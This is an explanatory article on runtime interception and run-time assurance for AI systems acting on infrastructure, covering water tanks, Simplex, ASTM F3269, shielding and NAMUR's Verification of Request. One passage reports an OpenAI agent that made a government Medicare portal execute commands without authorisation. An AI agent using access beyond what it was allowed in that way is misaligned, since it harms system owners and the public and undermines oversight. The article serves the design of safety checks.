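# Standards for checking AI outputs before they act on critical infrastructure

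## What is runtime interception, and where would it sit?

Runtime interception means holding an AI system's output before it reaches a machine, checking it, and then passing it on, altering it or discarding it. These machines run critical infrastructure, including power grids, water works, process plants, and the software that other services depend on. Engineers can place the check at several points, and what it can accomplish depends a good deal on the point they choose.

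### From the control room to the valve

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, attributes many of the differences between OT and IT to the direct effect that logic running in OT has on the physical world.

For example, a water works might fill a storage tank through a motorised inlet valve. An operator in the control room wants the tank fuller before a hot afternoon, so they change its setpoint, the value a controller is set to maintain, from 3.5 to 4.0 metres. They enter the change in a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects and displays readings from the whole site and sends commands to the controllers. The SCADA system writes the new setpoint into the memory of a programmable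 logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the tank.

The PLC repeats one short program many times a second: read the inputs, calculate, set the outputs. One of its inputs comes from a sensor that measures the water level. The PLC subtracts the measured level from the setpoint to get the error, *e*, and then works out how far to open the valve, *u*, typically with a formula of this kind:

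*u* = *K*₁ · *e* + *K*₂ · ∫ *e* d*t*

The first term responds to the current error and the second to the error accumulated over time. An engineer tunes the two constants to suit the tank. The result goes to an actuator, a device that turns a signal into motion, in this case the motor on the valve. Water flows in, the level rises, the error shrinks and the valve closes again. Engineers call this a closed loop. It runs without human involvement once the operator has chosen the target.

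Where an overflow could hurt people, the tank also has a safety instrumented system, a separate, certified set of equipment with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve. If the water passes, say, 4.8 metres, this system shuts the inlet regardless of the PLC's output. A shut inlet is the safe state, meaning a condition of the plant in which a particular hazard cannot develop. Here that hazard is overflow, and shutting the inlet does not help a town that is running out of water.

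These layers are usually described with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and a consortium of industry and Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It numbers the layers upwards from the physical process, so the operator's command above travelled from Level 2 to Level 0. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

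| Purdue level | At the water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, valve motor | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA system, operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
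| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian (the database of past readings) | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and agents for office workflow, analysis of plant data |

### The guardrail and its two parts

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism outside the AI model that checks each proposed action while the system is running and can allow, change or block it. A proposed action is any AI output that would change equipment or software if a person or machine carried it out. Within the guardrail, a decision point judges the action, and an enforcement point holds it until the decision arrives and then applies the decision. The two points may be on the same device or far apart. We distinguish them because they fail in different ways. A decision point with poor information approves bad commands, and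 an enforcement point that can be bypassed lets commands through even when the decision was to block them.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) formalises runtime interception for AI that manages cloud software. The model produces a structured intent, *i*, and a justification for it. A deterministic function *E* takes the intent, the true state of the system *s* and a set of policies *P*, and returns 1 or 0. An execution operator *X* carries out the action only if *E*(*i*, *s*, *P*) = 1. *E* corresponds to the decision point and *X* to the enforcement point. *E* can only approve or refuse, but a guardrail in a plant will often need a third option, such as reducing a requested 6.0 metres to a permitted 4.5. The paper's safety guarantees also depend on every change to the system passing through *X*. On a real site, whether this holds depends on cabling, passwords and network layout,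 which someone has to check in place.

Developers also train models to behave well, but training makes good behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Given the same state and goal, the same model can propose conflicting actions at different times, which is why He and Yu treat model outputs as proposals. A guardrail checks the output regardless of how well the model was trained.

Filters for harmful content check language, so they can't replace runtime interception either. "Set tank 3 to 6.0 metres" contains nothing offensive, but it could be dangerous, depending on the height of tank 3. Monitoring after the event does cover actions, and investigators need the logs, but it happens too late to stop the tank from overflowing.

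A guardrail more closely resembles a safety instrumented system, which also acts during operation and can overrule a controller. But the safety system responds to the measured condition of the plant, after the water has passed a limit, and has no information about the command that caused it. A guardrail checks the command before the water moves. A plant with both has two chances to stop an overflow. This is roughly the idea behind run-time assurance, the practice of bounding an untrusted controller with a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback.

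### Four routes from an AI output to equipment

The mildest route is advice. A forecasting model recommends 4.0 metres, and the operator decides whether to enter it. The operator is then nominally both the decision point and the enforcement point, but this may be a weak check, since an operator who approves every recommendation does little more than delay it. CISA cautions that staff who rely on AI can lose manual skills and misread its outputs, and that false alarms add to their mental load.

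A software check on AI advice could sit before or after the operator. Between the model and the screen, it receives the recommendation and any reasons that come with it, but not the operator's eventual command, which may differ. After the operator enters a command, it receives the exact command, but usually no sign that an AI suggested it. The second position is probably safer, since a command for 6.0 metres will flood the site whether it came from a person or an AI. However, the plant cannot apply stricter limits to AI-derived commands unless the screen labels their origin.

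When no person enters the setpoint, the AI system writes it to the controller itself. Of the four routes, this looks the easiest to guard. A setpoint is a single number with a known unit and range, so a decision point can compare it with fixed limits and with the previous value. There is also time for the check, because the PLC keeps using the old setpoint until the new one arrives. The delay is normally harmless, but not if the command was needed to drain a cracked tank. An AI system that drove the valve directly, in place of the PLC's formula, would leave far less time for checking. CISA notes that AI may fail to meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. A guardrail would add its own delay to the AI's.

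The check on a setpoint could go upstream of the SCADA system or inside the PLC. Upstream, it can use the state of the whole site, including the other tanks, the pumps and the maintenance schedule. Inside the PLC, it catches every write whatever its origin and has a fresh sensor reading, but it covers only one tank and has little computing power. Checks inside PLCs can miss commands that are harmful only in combination. For example, three tanks that start filling together can starve a water main, even though each PLC's check would pass its own command. Slow drift can also get past a check, because twenty small increases may each pass a limit on step size, so the check also needs a limit on the total change or a record of what it has already approved.

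An AI system can also change the control logic, the program that the PLC runs. It might retune the formula or delete the line that caps the setpoint at 4.5 metres, which would remove any check inside the PLC. The natural time to intercept such a change is when an engineering workstation downloads the new program to the controller. A check at that point has the complete old and new programs, so it can compare them line by line and run the new one on a test controller. CISA recommends testing AI systems outside production, and says that virtual controllers can speed this up when testers don't need to model the physical effects.

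A check at the download cannot cover the full range of conditions that the program will later meet. After the download, the PLC issues its own commands without sending them back through the checkpoint, so one approval covers everything the new program does. A mistaken approval therefore does the most harm when it is for a logic change, and there is a case for refusing to automate such approvals at all. Many PLCs already have a crude way to enforce this, a physical key switch that software cannot turn. NIST advises leaving the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming them.

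In the remaining route, an AI's output at first passes only through software. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function in another system. That system may manage cloud servers that a utility or a hospital depends on. In an example from He and Yu, an agent misjudges the context and targets a critical database with a validly formed command to terminate cloud servers. A tool call may also go to a SCADA server and become a setpoint, in which case it can be intercepted at two points.

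A gateway between the agent and the other system can hold each call while it is checked. The gateway receives the function name, the arguments, the agent's identity and perhaps a stated reason. In the database example, the decision point also has to look up what the target is and what depends on it, using the system's true state rather than the agent's account of it. He and Yu built a prototype of this kind for cloud infrastructure. Policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe intents in their benchmark, and a further check, on whether the intent fitted its justification and the context given to the model, rejected the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. Blocking every unsafe intent in their own benchmark is weak evidence about attacks that the benchmark lacks, and the prototype controlled no physical plant. The short delay does suggest that speed need not be an obstacle to this approach.

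### How far AI control has gone

Control loops have run without people for decades, so automation itself is not new. The important question for a guardrail is whether an AI output enters the loop without a person in between. The label "AI-enabled" does little to answer this, because CISA applies it to any OT system or network with at least one AI component, even if that component only produces a maintenance forecast that feeds into no other system.

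As of December 2025, CISA placed predictive machine-learning models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In nearly all the uses it lists at the supervisory levels, the model raises an alert, forecasts a failure or recommends a step, and a person acts. The exception is Level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks that include load balancing and keeping a known safe state. Those tasks sound like closed-loop use, though they are narrow and very different from a language model controlling a valve. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", which is the logic route described above.

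It is hard to say how common closed-loop use is. CISA lists established and potential applications together, gives no count, and names no plant where AI closes the loop. The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop and urge caution about AI that updates control logic. This suggests that they take both possibilities seriously, but it doesn't show how many operators have tried either. The safest reading is that AI was normally used for advice in 2025, and that there was some closed-loop use, though its extent is unknown.

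Agents that act on software seem to be further along in deployment. He and Yu write that language-model agents increasingly issue calls that change real systems, often with little or no check before execution. They also cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, an audit of 30 deployed agent systems. Only four of the systems came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

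Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how an internal OpenAI agent entered a public system without authorisation. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health institute, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, the model got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

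The agent read files on a statistics server but did not operate physical equipment. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

The episode also shows how slow monitoring after the event can be. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, according to Information Age, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, and the agency's staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The government has since said it will make AI companies report such incidents, according to Jose in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Faster reporting would have shortened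 the delay but would not have prevented the agent's intrusion.

A guardrail might have stopped the agent, depending on where it sat. One that guarded only the portal's administrative commands would have been useless, because the agent's instructions came in through an interface meant for public queries. A check at OpenAI's end on the agent's outgoing tool calls would have received the request before it was sent, but it would still have had to detect that a query to a statistics page carried instructions for the server behind it.

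## How do engineers keep an untrusted controller within safe limits?

Engineers usually use run-time assurance, which leaves the untrusted controller unchanged and adds a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback. It is attractive for AI because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, which can be far simpler than the controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when the controller changes. This saves a lot of work when a developer updates an AI model every few months.

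### From factory upgrades to an aircraft standard

The method started with a factory problem unrelated to AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found better setpoints for a process and proved them on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted them because the technician who had written the PLC programs had left, the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process, and the line manager would not risk another attempt.

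Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains the same ones. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one. If they upgrade the majority, the new version controls the system, including any bugs it has.

Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a new controller runs alongside a trusted one. The two can issue quite different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same safety constraints. To define those constraints, Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh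 and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the idea on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which chip makers use to lay down thin films.

Aviation then adopted the method. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to it in 2013, and the standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of its practice, F3269-17, in 2017. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace that edition to NASA's work on automatic safety systems for small drones.

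ASTM lists the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), as active. The revision broadened the 2017 title from the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft systems to the behavior of aircraft systems, and added an arrangement for several monitors working together. Its drafters wanted to specify what each component must achieve and leave the choice of design to the builder.

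### What the current practice requires

F3269-21's name for the untrusted controller is the "complex function". It can be any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, such as a machine-learning model or an off-the-shelf product. A human pilot can also fill the role. Four trusted components surround it. At a water tank where an AI system controls the inlet valve, they would work like this:

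| Component | Job at the tank | Main requirements in F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Rejects level readings that are out of range or don't fit the flow meters | Clean all untrusted data; check all data for consistency; output the accuracy, precision, update rate and latency of the data |
| Safety monitor | Compares the level, the AI's command or both with a threshold | Evaluate continuously; detect behavior that will take the system out of its safe state; select exactly one source of commands at a time |
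| Switch | Sends the valve either the AI's command or the fallback's | Take its selection only from the monitor; have exactly one source of output at all times |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Shuts the inlet | Use only trusted data; have an output ready at the moment of selection; keep the output within bounds |

The monitor serves as the decision point and the switch as the enforcement point. The input manager checks that each sensor reading is in range and consistent with the others. If the flow meters show a net inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second into a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres, the level should rise by 5 millimetres a second. A level reading that stays at 3.9 metres for a minute is in range, but either it or the flow meters must be wrong.

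When the monitor evaluates the AI's command directly, that command also passes through the input manager first. The working group was still debating this route when Nagarajan and colleagues described the draft. The concern was that data from an untrusted source could corrupt the monitor. This concern seems even stronger with a language model, whose output may be malformed or contain text that an attacker planted.

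Designers must define two boundaries. The outer boundary, called the predefined bounds, marks the edge of acceptable operation, and any violation of it is a failure of the run-time assurance system. When the system crosses the inner boundary, called the trigger threshold, the monitor hands control to the fallback. If the fallback brings the system back inside the threshold, the complex function can resume. Otherwise, the fallback may have to hold the system between the threshold and the bounds for as long as the problem lasts.

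Designers must also calculate the coverage, meaning the operating points at which the whole arrangement works. If *F* is the set of points at which at least one fallback can keep the system safe, and *M* is the set at which at least one monitor can detect trouble, then

coverage = *F* ∩ *M*

If a drone can detect ice on its wings but has no fallback that can fly with ice, it has no coverage in icing conditions. ASTM requires designers to ensure the system operates only within its coverage.

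Other requirements cover the time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, harmful jolts when control switches, and failures of the trusted components. A separate safety assessment sets the integrity level those components must reach. The requirements give no figures for thresholds, response times or false-alarm rates, so designers have to set them for their own aircraft. ASTM also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. If an AI system keeps reaching the threshold, the plant spends much of the day under its fallback, which usually performs worse.

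ASTM developed the practice for unmanned aircraft of all sizes and classes, and says it may also suit aviation ground systems and some aspects of approving crewed aircraft. The practice does not cover power, water or process plants. A water utility could borrow the architecture, but it would have to work out its own bounds and find someone competent to check them.

### Why the monitor must act before the limit

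A system can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can prevent the collision. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can go on obeying them. In symbols, a set *S* inside the constraint set is safe if

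*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S* ⟹ *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

where *x*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t*. For a car that can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). With good brakes (*a* = 8 metres per second squared), two feet allows about 7 miles an hour.

The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the plant. Worse brakes make the set smaller, for example, and engineers can't tell whether a tank is safe at 4.8 metres without knowing how quickly the inlet closes.

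Suppose that a tank has an area of 10 square metres and the water must never rise above 5.0 metres. The net inflow is at most 0.1 cubic metres a second, so the level rises by at most 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 metres a second. The sensor may be wrong by 0.05 metres. The total delay is 20 seconds, which includes the sensor's update, the monitor's decision, the message to the valve and the valve's travel. During that delay the level can rise by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 metres. The highest reading at which inflow may continue is therefore

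5.0 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 4.75 metres

The guardrail must refuse inflow when the reading is above 4.75 metres, because at that reading the water may really be at 4.80 metres and may reach 5.00 metres 20 seconds later. In ASTM's terms, 5.0 metres is the predefined bound and 4.75 metres is the trigger threshold.

Most of the lost height comes from the delay. A valve that takes another 20 seconds to close would lower the threshold to 4.55 metres, while a perfect sensor would raise it only to 4.80. If the tank also has a separate safety system that trips at 4.8 metres, the threshold has to be lower still, or water entering while the guardrail's valve closes could trip that system.

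This calculation assumes the worst case, but on most days the inflow is below its maximum and the sensor is nearly right. On those days, the guardrail will block water that would have done no harm, which may annoy an operator who needs a full tank before a hot afternoon.

An engineer can do this calculation once, on paper, for one tank. For more complicated systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that runs the check during operation. It predicts the state the proposed command would produce and simulates the fallback from there. It passes the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe. Engineers therefore don't have to map the whole safe set in advance. However, the method takes computing power at the moment of decision, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the recovery gets longer.

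### Refusing a command or trimming it

A Simplex monitor either passes the command or switches to the fallback. Near the threshold, it can switch repeatedly between the two, which is called chattering. For example, the inlet shuts when the tank reaches 4.75 metres and opens again when the level drops by a centimetre, and the repeated switching wears out the valve. ASTM advises designers to prevent this. One remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a level below 4.6 metres or a reset by an operator.

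Minimal correction works differently. The guardrail looks for the permitted command that is closest to the proposed one, and it needs a rule for what is permitted. A common rule is the control barrier condition. Let *h* be the margin, which for the tank is 4.75 metres minus the level, and let *r* be a rate that the engineer chooses. The condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*r* · *h*

The margin between the water level and the threshold may shrink no faster than the chosen rate times the margin, so the maximum speed at which the water may approach the threshold falls as it gets closer.

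With *r* = 0.01 per second and the water at 4.5 metres, the margin is 0.25 metres, so the level may rise by at most 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 metres per second. If the AI system proposes full inflow, which would raise the level by 0.01 metres per second, the guardrail cuts the rise to a quarter of that. The permitted inflow falls as the tank fills. At the maximum permitted inflow, the margin halves about every 69 seconds and, in the ideal model, never reaches zero.

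Engineers have to measure the margin from 4.75 metres, because measuring it from 5.0 metres would leave no allowance for the delay or the sensor error. Measuring from 5.0 would give a margin of 0.5 metres, and the guardrail would permit a rise of 0.005 metres a second.

Trimming is smoother than blocking, but it starts earlier. With *r* = 0.01, the guardrail begins to reduce full inflow at 3.75 metres, one metre below the level at which a simple block would act. Raising *r* to 0.04 moves the start to 4.5 metres but makes the reduction sharper near the end. The choice depends on how much harm slow filling and abrupt valve movements would each do to the plant.

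Trimming a request to fit safe limits works for setpoints and valve positions, where carrying out part of the request still makes sense. The guardrail must also report what it changed, because otherwise the AI system may base later plans on water that was never delivered.

### Shielding for all-or-nothing commands

Many commands, such as opening a circuit breaker or deleting a database, can't be reduced to a safe level. Engineers handle these with shielding, which removes unsafe actions from the choices available at each moment and lets the controller choose among the rest. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) cites shielding as one of the ways robotics adds a supervisory layer to a learned controller.

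To build a shield, an engineer lists the system's states and marks each one that breaks a limit. The engineer then marks every state where every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until no new states qualify. In the remaining states, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked one.

For example, a pumping station has pumps A and B, and at least one must run to maintain pressure in the mains. Both are running, but B is overheating and may stop at any time. A rule that only counted running pumps would allow the controller to stop A, because one pump would still be running. The shield blocks this because B could then fail before A could be restarted. It would allow the controller to stop B.

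The number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the system. A network with 40 breakers has 2⁴⁰ combinations of open and closed, or about 1.1 trillion, even before counting loads and temperatures. A shield for a large system therefore has to use a simplified model, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the model matches the real system.

### Evidence from aircraft

The F-16 fighter perhaps offers the clearest record of run-time assurance in service. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping it with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. The monitor predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a terrain map. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

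Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called on him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By about 2020, Hook and Skoog credited the system with saving nine lives.

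The developers based the timing of the automatic recovery on a 1995 study. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would have acted already.

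The developers also ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot in a study of the system thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Control-room staff might well turn off a guardrail too if it kept rejecting water levels of 4.75 metres when nothing was wrong.

Nine lives saved are strong evidence that the method can work outside a laboratory. But that count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and the problem suits the method unusually well. Mountains don't move, a database describes them, and one manoeuvre deals with most cases. The untrusted controller is also a trained pilot who very rarely fails, and so is much easier to guard than an AI system that may continually make bad proposals.

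*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) reports a demonstration closer to AI control. A neural network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating the centre line's position from camera images. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

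Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line, one using GPS, one using conventional image processing and one using motion sensors. They were not fully independent, because the system also used the image-based estimate to reset the GPS position, and started the motion-sensor estimate from the better of the other two. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe with both badly trained networks. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or any error rates, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how often the monitors would miss a problem. He also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a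 fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

### Where the method fails in a large grid or network

Run-time assurance needs a model of the process, a state that sensors can measure, and a fallback that works from every state in which the monitor may trigger it. Sha and colleagues made part of this explicit in 1995 by assuming that the plant's states were observable and controllable. A water tank comes close to meeting these conditions, but a large grid often does not. Most of the published analysis concerns vehicles, so applying it to a grid takes some inference.

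The tank can be modelled with a single division, but a power grid is harder to model. Opening one line immediately shifts its power onto the others, in amounts that depend on which lines are in service that hour. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for calculating safe sets in advance generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables, and that the sets they produce can be much smaller than the true ones. A grid operator might end up with a guardrail that blocks ordinary commands. Simulating the fallback during operation would help, but the simulation would have to account for how customers, neighbouring grids and protective relays act during the period it covers. A network of software services may have no usable model of how thousands of programs will react when one goes down.

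Models are also most likely to be wrong during an emergency. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. A safe set that engineers calculated for an intact grid may be useless after a storm brings down two lines.

Engineers can allow for some of this by assuming a range of disturbances and requiring safety under all of them, as the tank calculation did with its maximum inflow and sensor error. But every allowance uses up margin. If the tank's sensor could be wrong by a metre, the threshold would fall to 3.8 metres. A grid that already runs near its limits may have no margin left.

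Measuring the system's state is a separate difficulty. Grid operators estimate the state of the whole grid from readings that arrive at different times and with gaps, and an attacker may falsify some of them. After the Stuxnet worm showed that industrial control systems could be attacked, Mohan, Bak and colleagues proposed a version of Simplex designed for security in *S3A* (2012). In a software network, some of the most important facts may be impossible to measure, such as whether an intruder already has a valid password. Ramnauth and colleagues faced a related problem when they built run-time checks for conversational AI. Their framework offers no absolute guarantee, partly because its estimate of the conversation's state is uncertain.

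The fallback may be the hardest condition to meet. A car can stop, and in a German Aerospace Center study that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area ends its flight, which is acceptable because the land below is unpopulated. A power grid has no comparable safe state, because a blackout is the harm operators want to avoid. Keeping the last setting is a sensible default for a tank, but after a power line fails, keeping the last setting may overload the next line. Software operators often fall back on the previous configuration, but this fails if the faulty change has cut the connection they need to restore it.

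ASTM's rule on coverage is hard to follow here as well. A drone without coverage in icing conditions can stay on the ground, but a grid operator can't choose which storms to operate in. At most, the operator could transfer control from the AI system to staff when the grid leaves the covered states. Those staff would then take over in difficult conditions, perhaps with little recent practice.

Run-time assurance looks more promising for small parts of a system, such as one tank, one battery or one substation, but keeping each part safe does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. ASTM accepts several run-time assurance systems side by side as long as they do not compete to output the same data. Systems at two substations would meet that condition because each commands its own equipment, yet both could shift power onto the same line.

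Aircraft designers have faced a milder form of this conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If a separate monitor handles each danger, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary as a result. Most people would accept that priority. When a grid is short of power, the corresponding decision is which customers to disconnect, and the utility would have to make it before writing the fallback.

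## How does infrastructure already check commands before carrying them out?

Chemical plants and electrical substations already hold some commands until checks are complete. Most of these checks are simpler than a run-time assurance monitor. They compare a command with fixed limits, the equipment's current state and a list of permitted requests. They don't predict what the plant will do afterwards, so they suit systems too large to model, but they rely more on the sender behaving sensibly.

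### A separate way into the process plant

NAMUR is an association of chemical manufacturers and other companies that use automation in the process industry. In 2016 it presented NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), a design for connecting new software to a plant without altering the control system. NAMUR defines the concept in its recommendation NE 175, dated July 2020.

According to NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021), plant operators made good use of their process data but not of the large amount of other data from modern sensors and field devices. NOA gives outside software access to this data through a second channel without changing the existing control system. Data leaves the control system through a data diode, which passes information in only one direction. An optimisation program in the cloud can therefore read a tank's level but cannot use the same channel to change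 the setpoint.

The program needs a different route to send anything back. NAMUR calls this route Verification of Request and describes it in NE 178, published in March 2025. The idea is several years older. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes three demonstrators from 2017 and 2018 that analysed valves, flow meters and pH sensors outside the control system. A guard let through only encrypted information that came from registered apps and fell within a specified range of values. The results appeared on the operator's screen as guidance, so a person still decided what to do.

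NE 178 goes further by letting a request that passes every check change the plant without an operator entering the request. Few plants seem to work this way yet. *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) mentions proprietary products from ABB and Emerson but says that industry has not yet fully implemented the NE 178 mechanism.

### The steps of Verification of Request

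Two German research groups have published working versions. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, by Pakala and Diedrich, describes a demonstrator from Magdeburg based on a draft of NE 178. Zhao and colleagues, at Aachen and Emden, worked from the published text and tested their system on a laboratory unit with a stirring motor.

Both systems separate the sender from the plant. In the Magdeburg system, the sender communicates only with a request server, which passes approved requests to a plant-side server. Only the plant-side server can write to the equipment.

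| Step | Question | Who answers it in Magdeburg | What failed this step in the Aachen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorization | Who is the sender, and may it make this request? | Request server | An unknown user; a known user without permission to change the motor |
| Verification | Is the request complete and valid? | Request server | A request with no description |
| Mapping | Which values in the control system would change? | Plant-side server | A request that matched no rule |
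| Acceptance | Is the plant ready for the change? | Plant-side server | A request made while a required member of staff was absent |
| Mapping verification | Is the resulting change allowed? | Plant-side server | A value outside the permitted range |

In the one valid request of the Aachen test, an administrator asked for a motor speed of 700 revolutions per minute. The system checked the certificate of the program that sent the request, then the user's name and password, and then whether the user's role allowed the change, which it did for administrators. The system then confirmed that the request contained a description, a priority, a parameter and a new value. A request from an operator called Alice failed because she could change only a flow rate.

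Mapping translates the sender's general request into specific changes. The Aachen system looks up the stated purpose, "motor speed configuration", in a set of rules written for that plant. The matching rule gives the values to change and the limits on each. One request can require several changes. For example, if a recipe fixes the proportions of its ingredients, raising the flow of one means raising the others too. If no rule matches, the system rejects the request.

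Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178 lists the five steps in the table. Zhao and colleagues add a sixth, propagation, between mapping and acceptance. In their system, requests wait in order of priority in a queue stored on disk, so a power cut does not erase it. Acceptance and mapping verification come after the queue, so both use the plant's state at the end of the wait. During acceptance, the system checks the operating mode, any warnings and whether the required staff are present. It then calculates the final values, compares them with the limits and writes either all of them or none.

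The wait can still cause trouble when a request specifies a relative change. Suppose two optimisation programs each read a flow of 10 litres a second and request a 30% increase. The system carries out the first request and raises the flow to 13. It then applies the second to the new flow, raising it to 16.9, although both requests were meant to raise it to 13. The range check prevents this only if the limit is below 16.9. Requesting an absolute value of 13 would avoid the problem.

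At every step, the servers timestamp and store both the request and the response. Feedback returns along the same path as the request, from the plant-side server to the request server and then to the sender. Under NE 178, the sender should learn the status of its request but nothing about the plant's internal design. This protects the owner's trade secrets and gives an attacker less information to use.

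It is hard to give useful feedback without revealing internal details. In the Aachen test, the message for the successful request included the internal name of the motor's setpoint, and one refusal listed the absence of key personnel as the reason. These details help an engineer find a fault, but they reveal more than NAMUR intended if the full text also reaches an outside sender.

The Aachen system handled all eight test cases correctly, one valid and seven invalid. Staff triggered the requests by hand, and each invalid case had a single, fairly obvious fault. The test therefore shows that each check can work, but it did not measure an error rate or include requests from an AI.

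Zhao and colleagues also note that NE 178 gives no specific guidance on how to implement each step. Two suppliers could follow it and still build systems that cannot exchange requests. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *NOA* describes a working group that aims to define both the interfaces between the steps and the profiles used to judge commercial products.

### The Magdeburg tank

Pakala and Diedrich's plant is a single water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. An ordinary controller opens and closes them to keep the water level between a minimum and a maximum. An outside program can only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed.

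In the paper's scenario, the program asks to close the inlet because of an unforeseen event outside the plant. The request contains an identifier, description, impact, priority and creation time. The request server confirms the sender's permission to make the request and identifies the valve. The plant-side server then finds the software variable that controls the valve. The request is accepted automatically because the tank needs no staff on site.

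The plant owner also requires that, if the supply may stop for good, the tank level must be above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. With a minimum of 1 metre and a maximum of 5, that is 3 metres. If the sensor reads 2.8 metres, the plant-side server rejects the request at mapping verification, the last step, and notifies the request server, which notifies the sender. If the sensor reads 3.2 metres, the plant-side server closes the inlet and then the outlet.

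The demonstrator illustrates why the last check belongs on the plant's side. In it, the sender is who it claims to be, has permission, and has sent a complete request for a real valve. The request is wrong only because of the water level at that moment, which the plant-side server reads directly.

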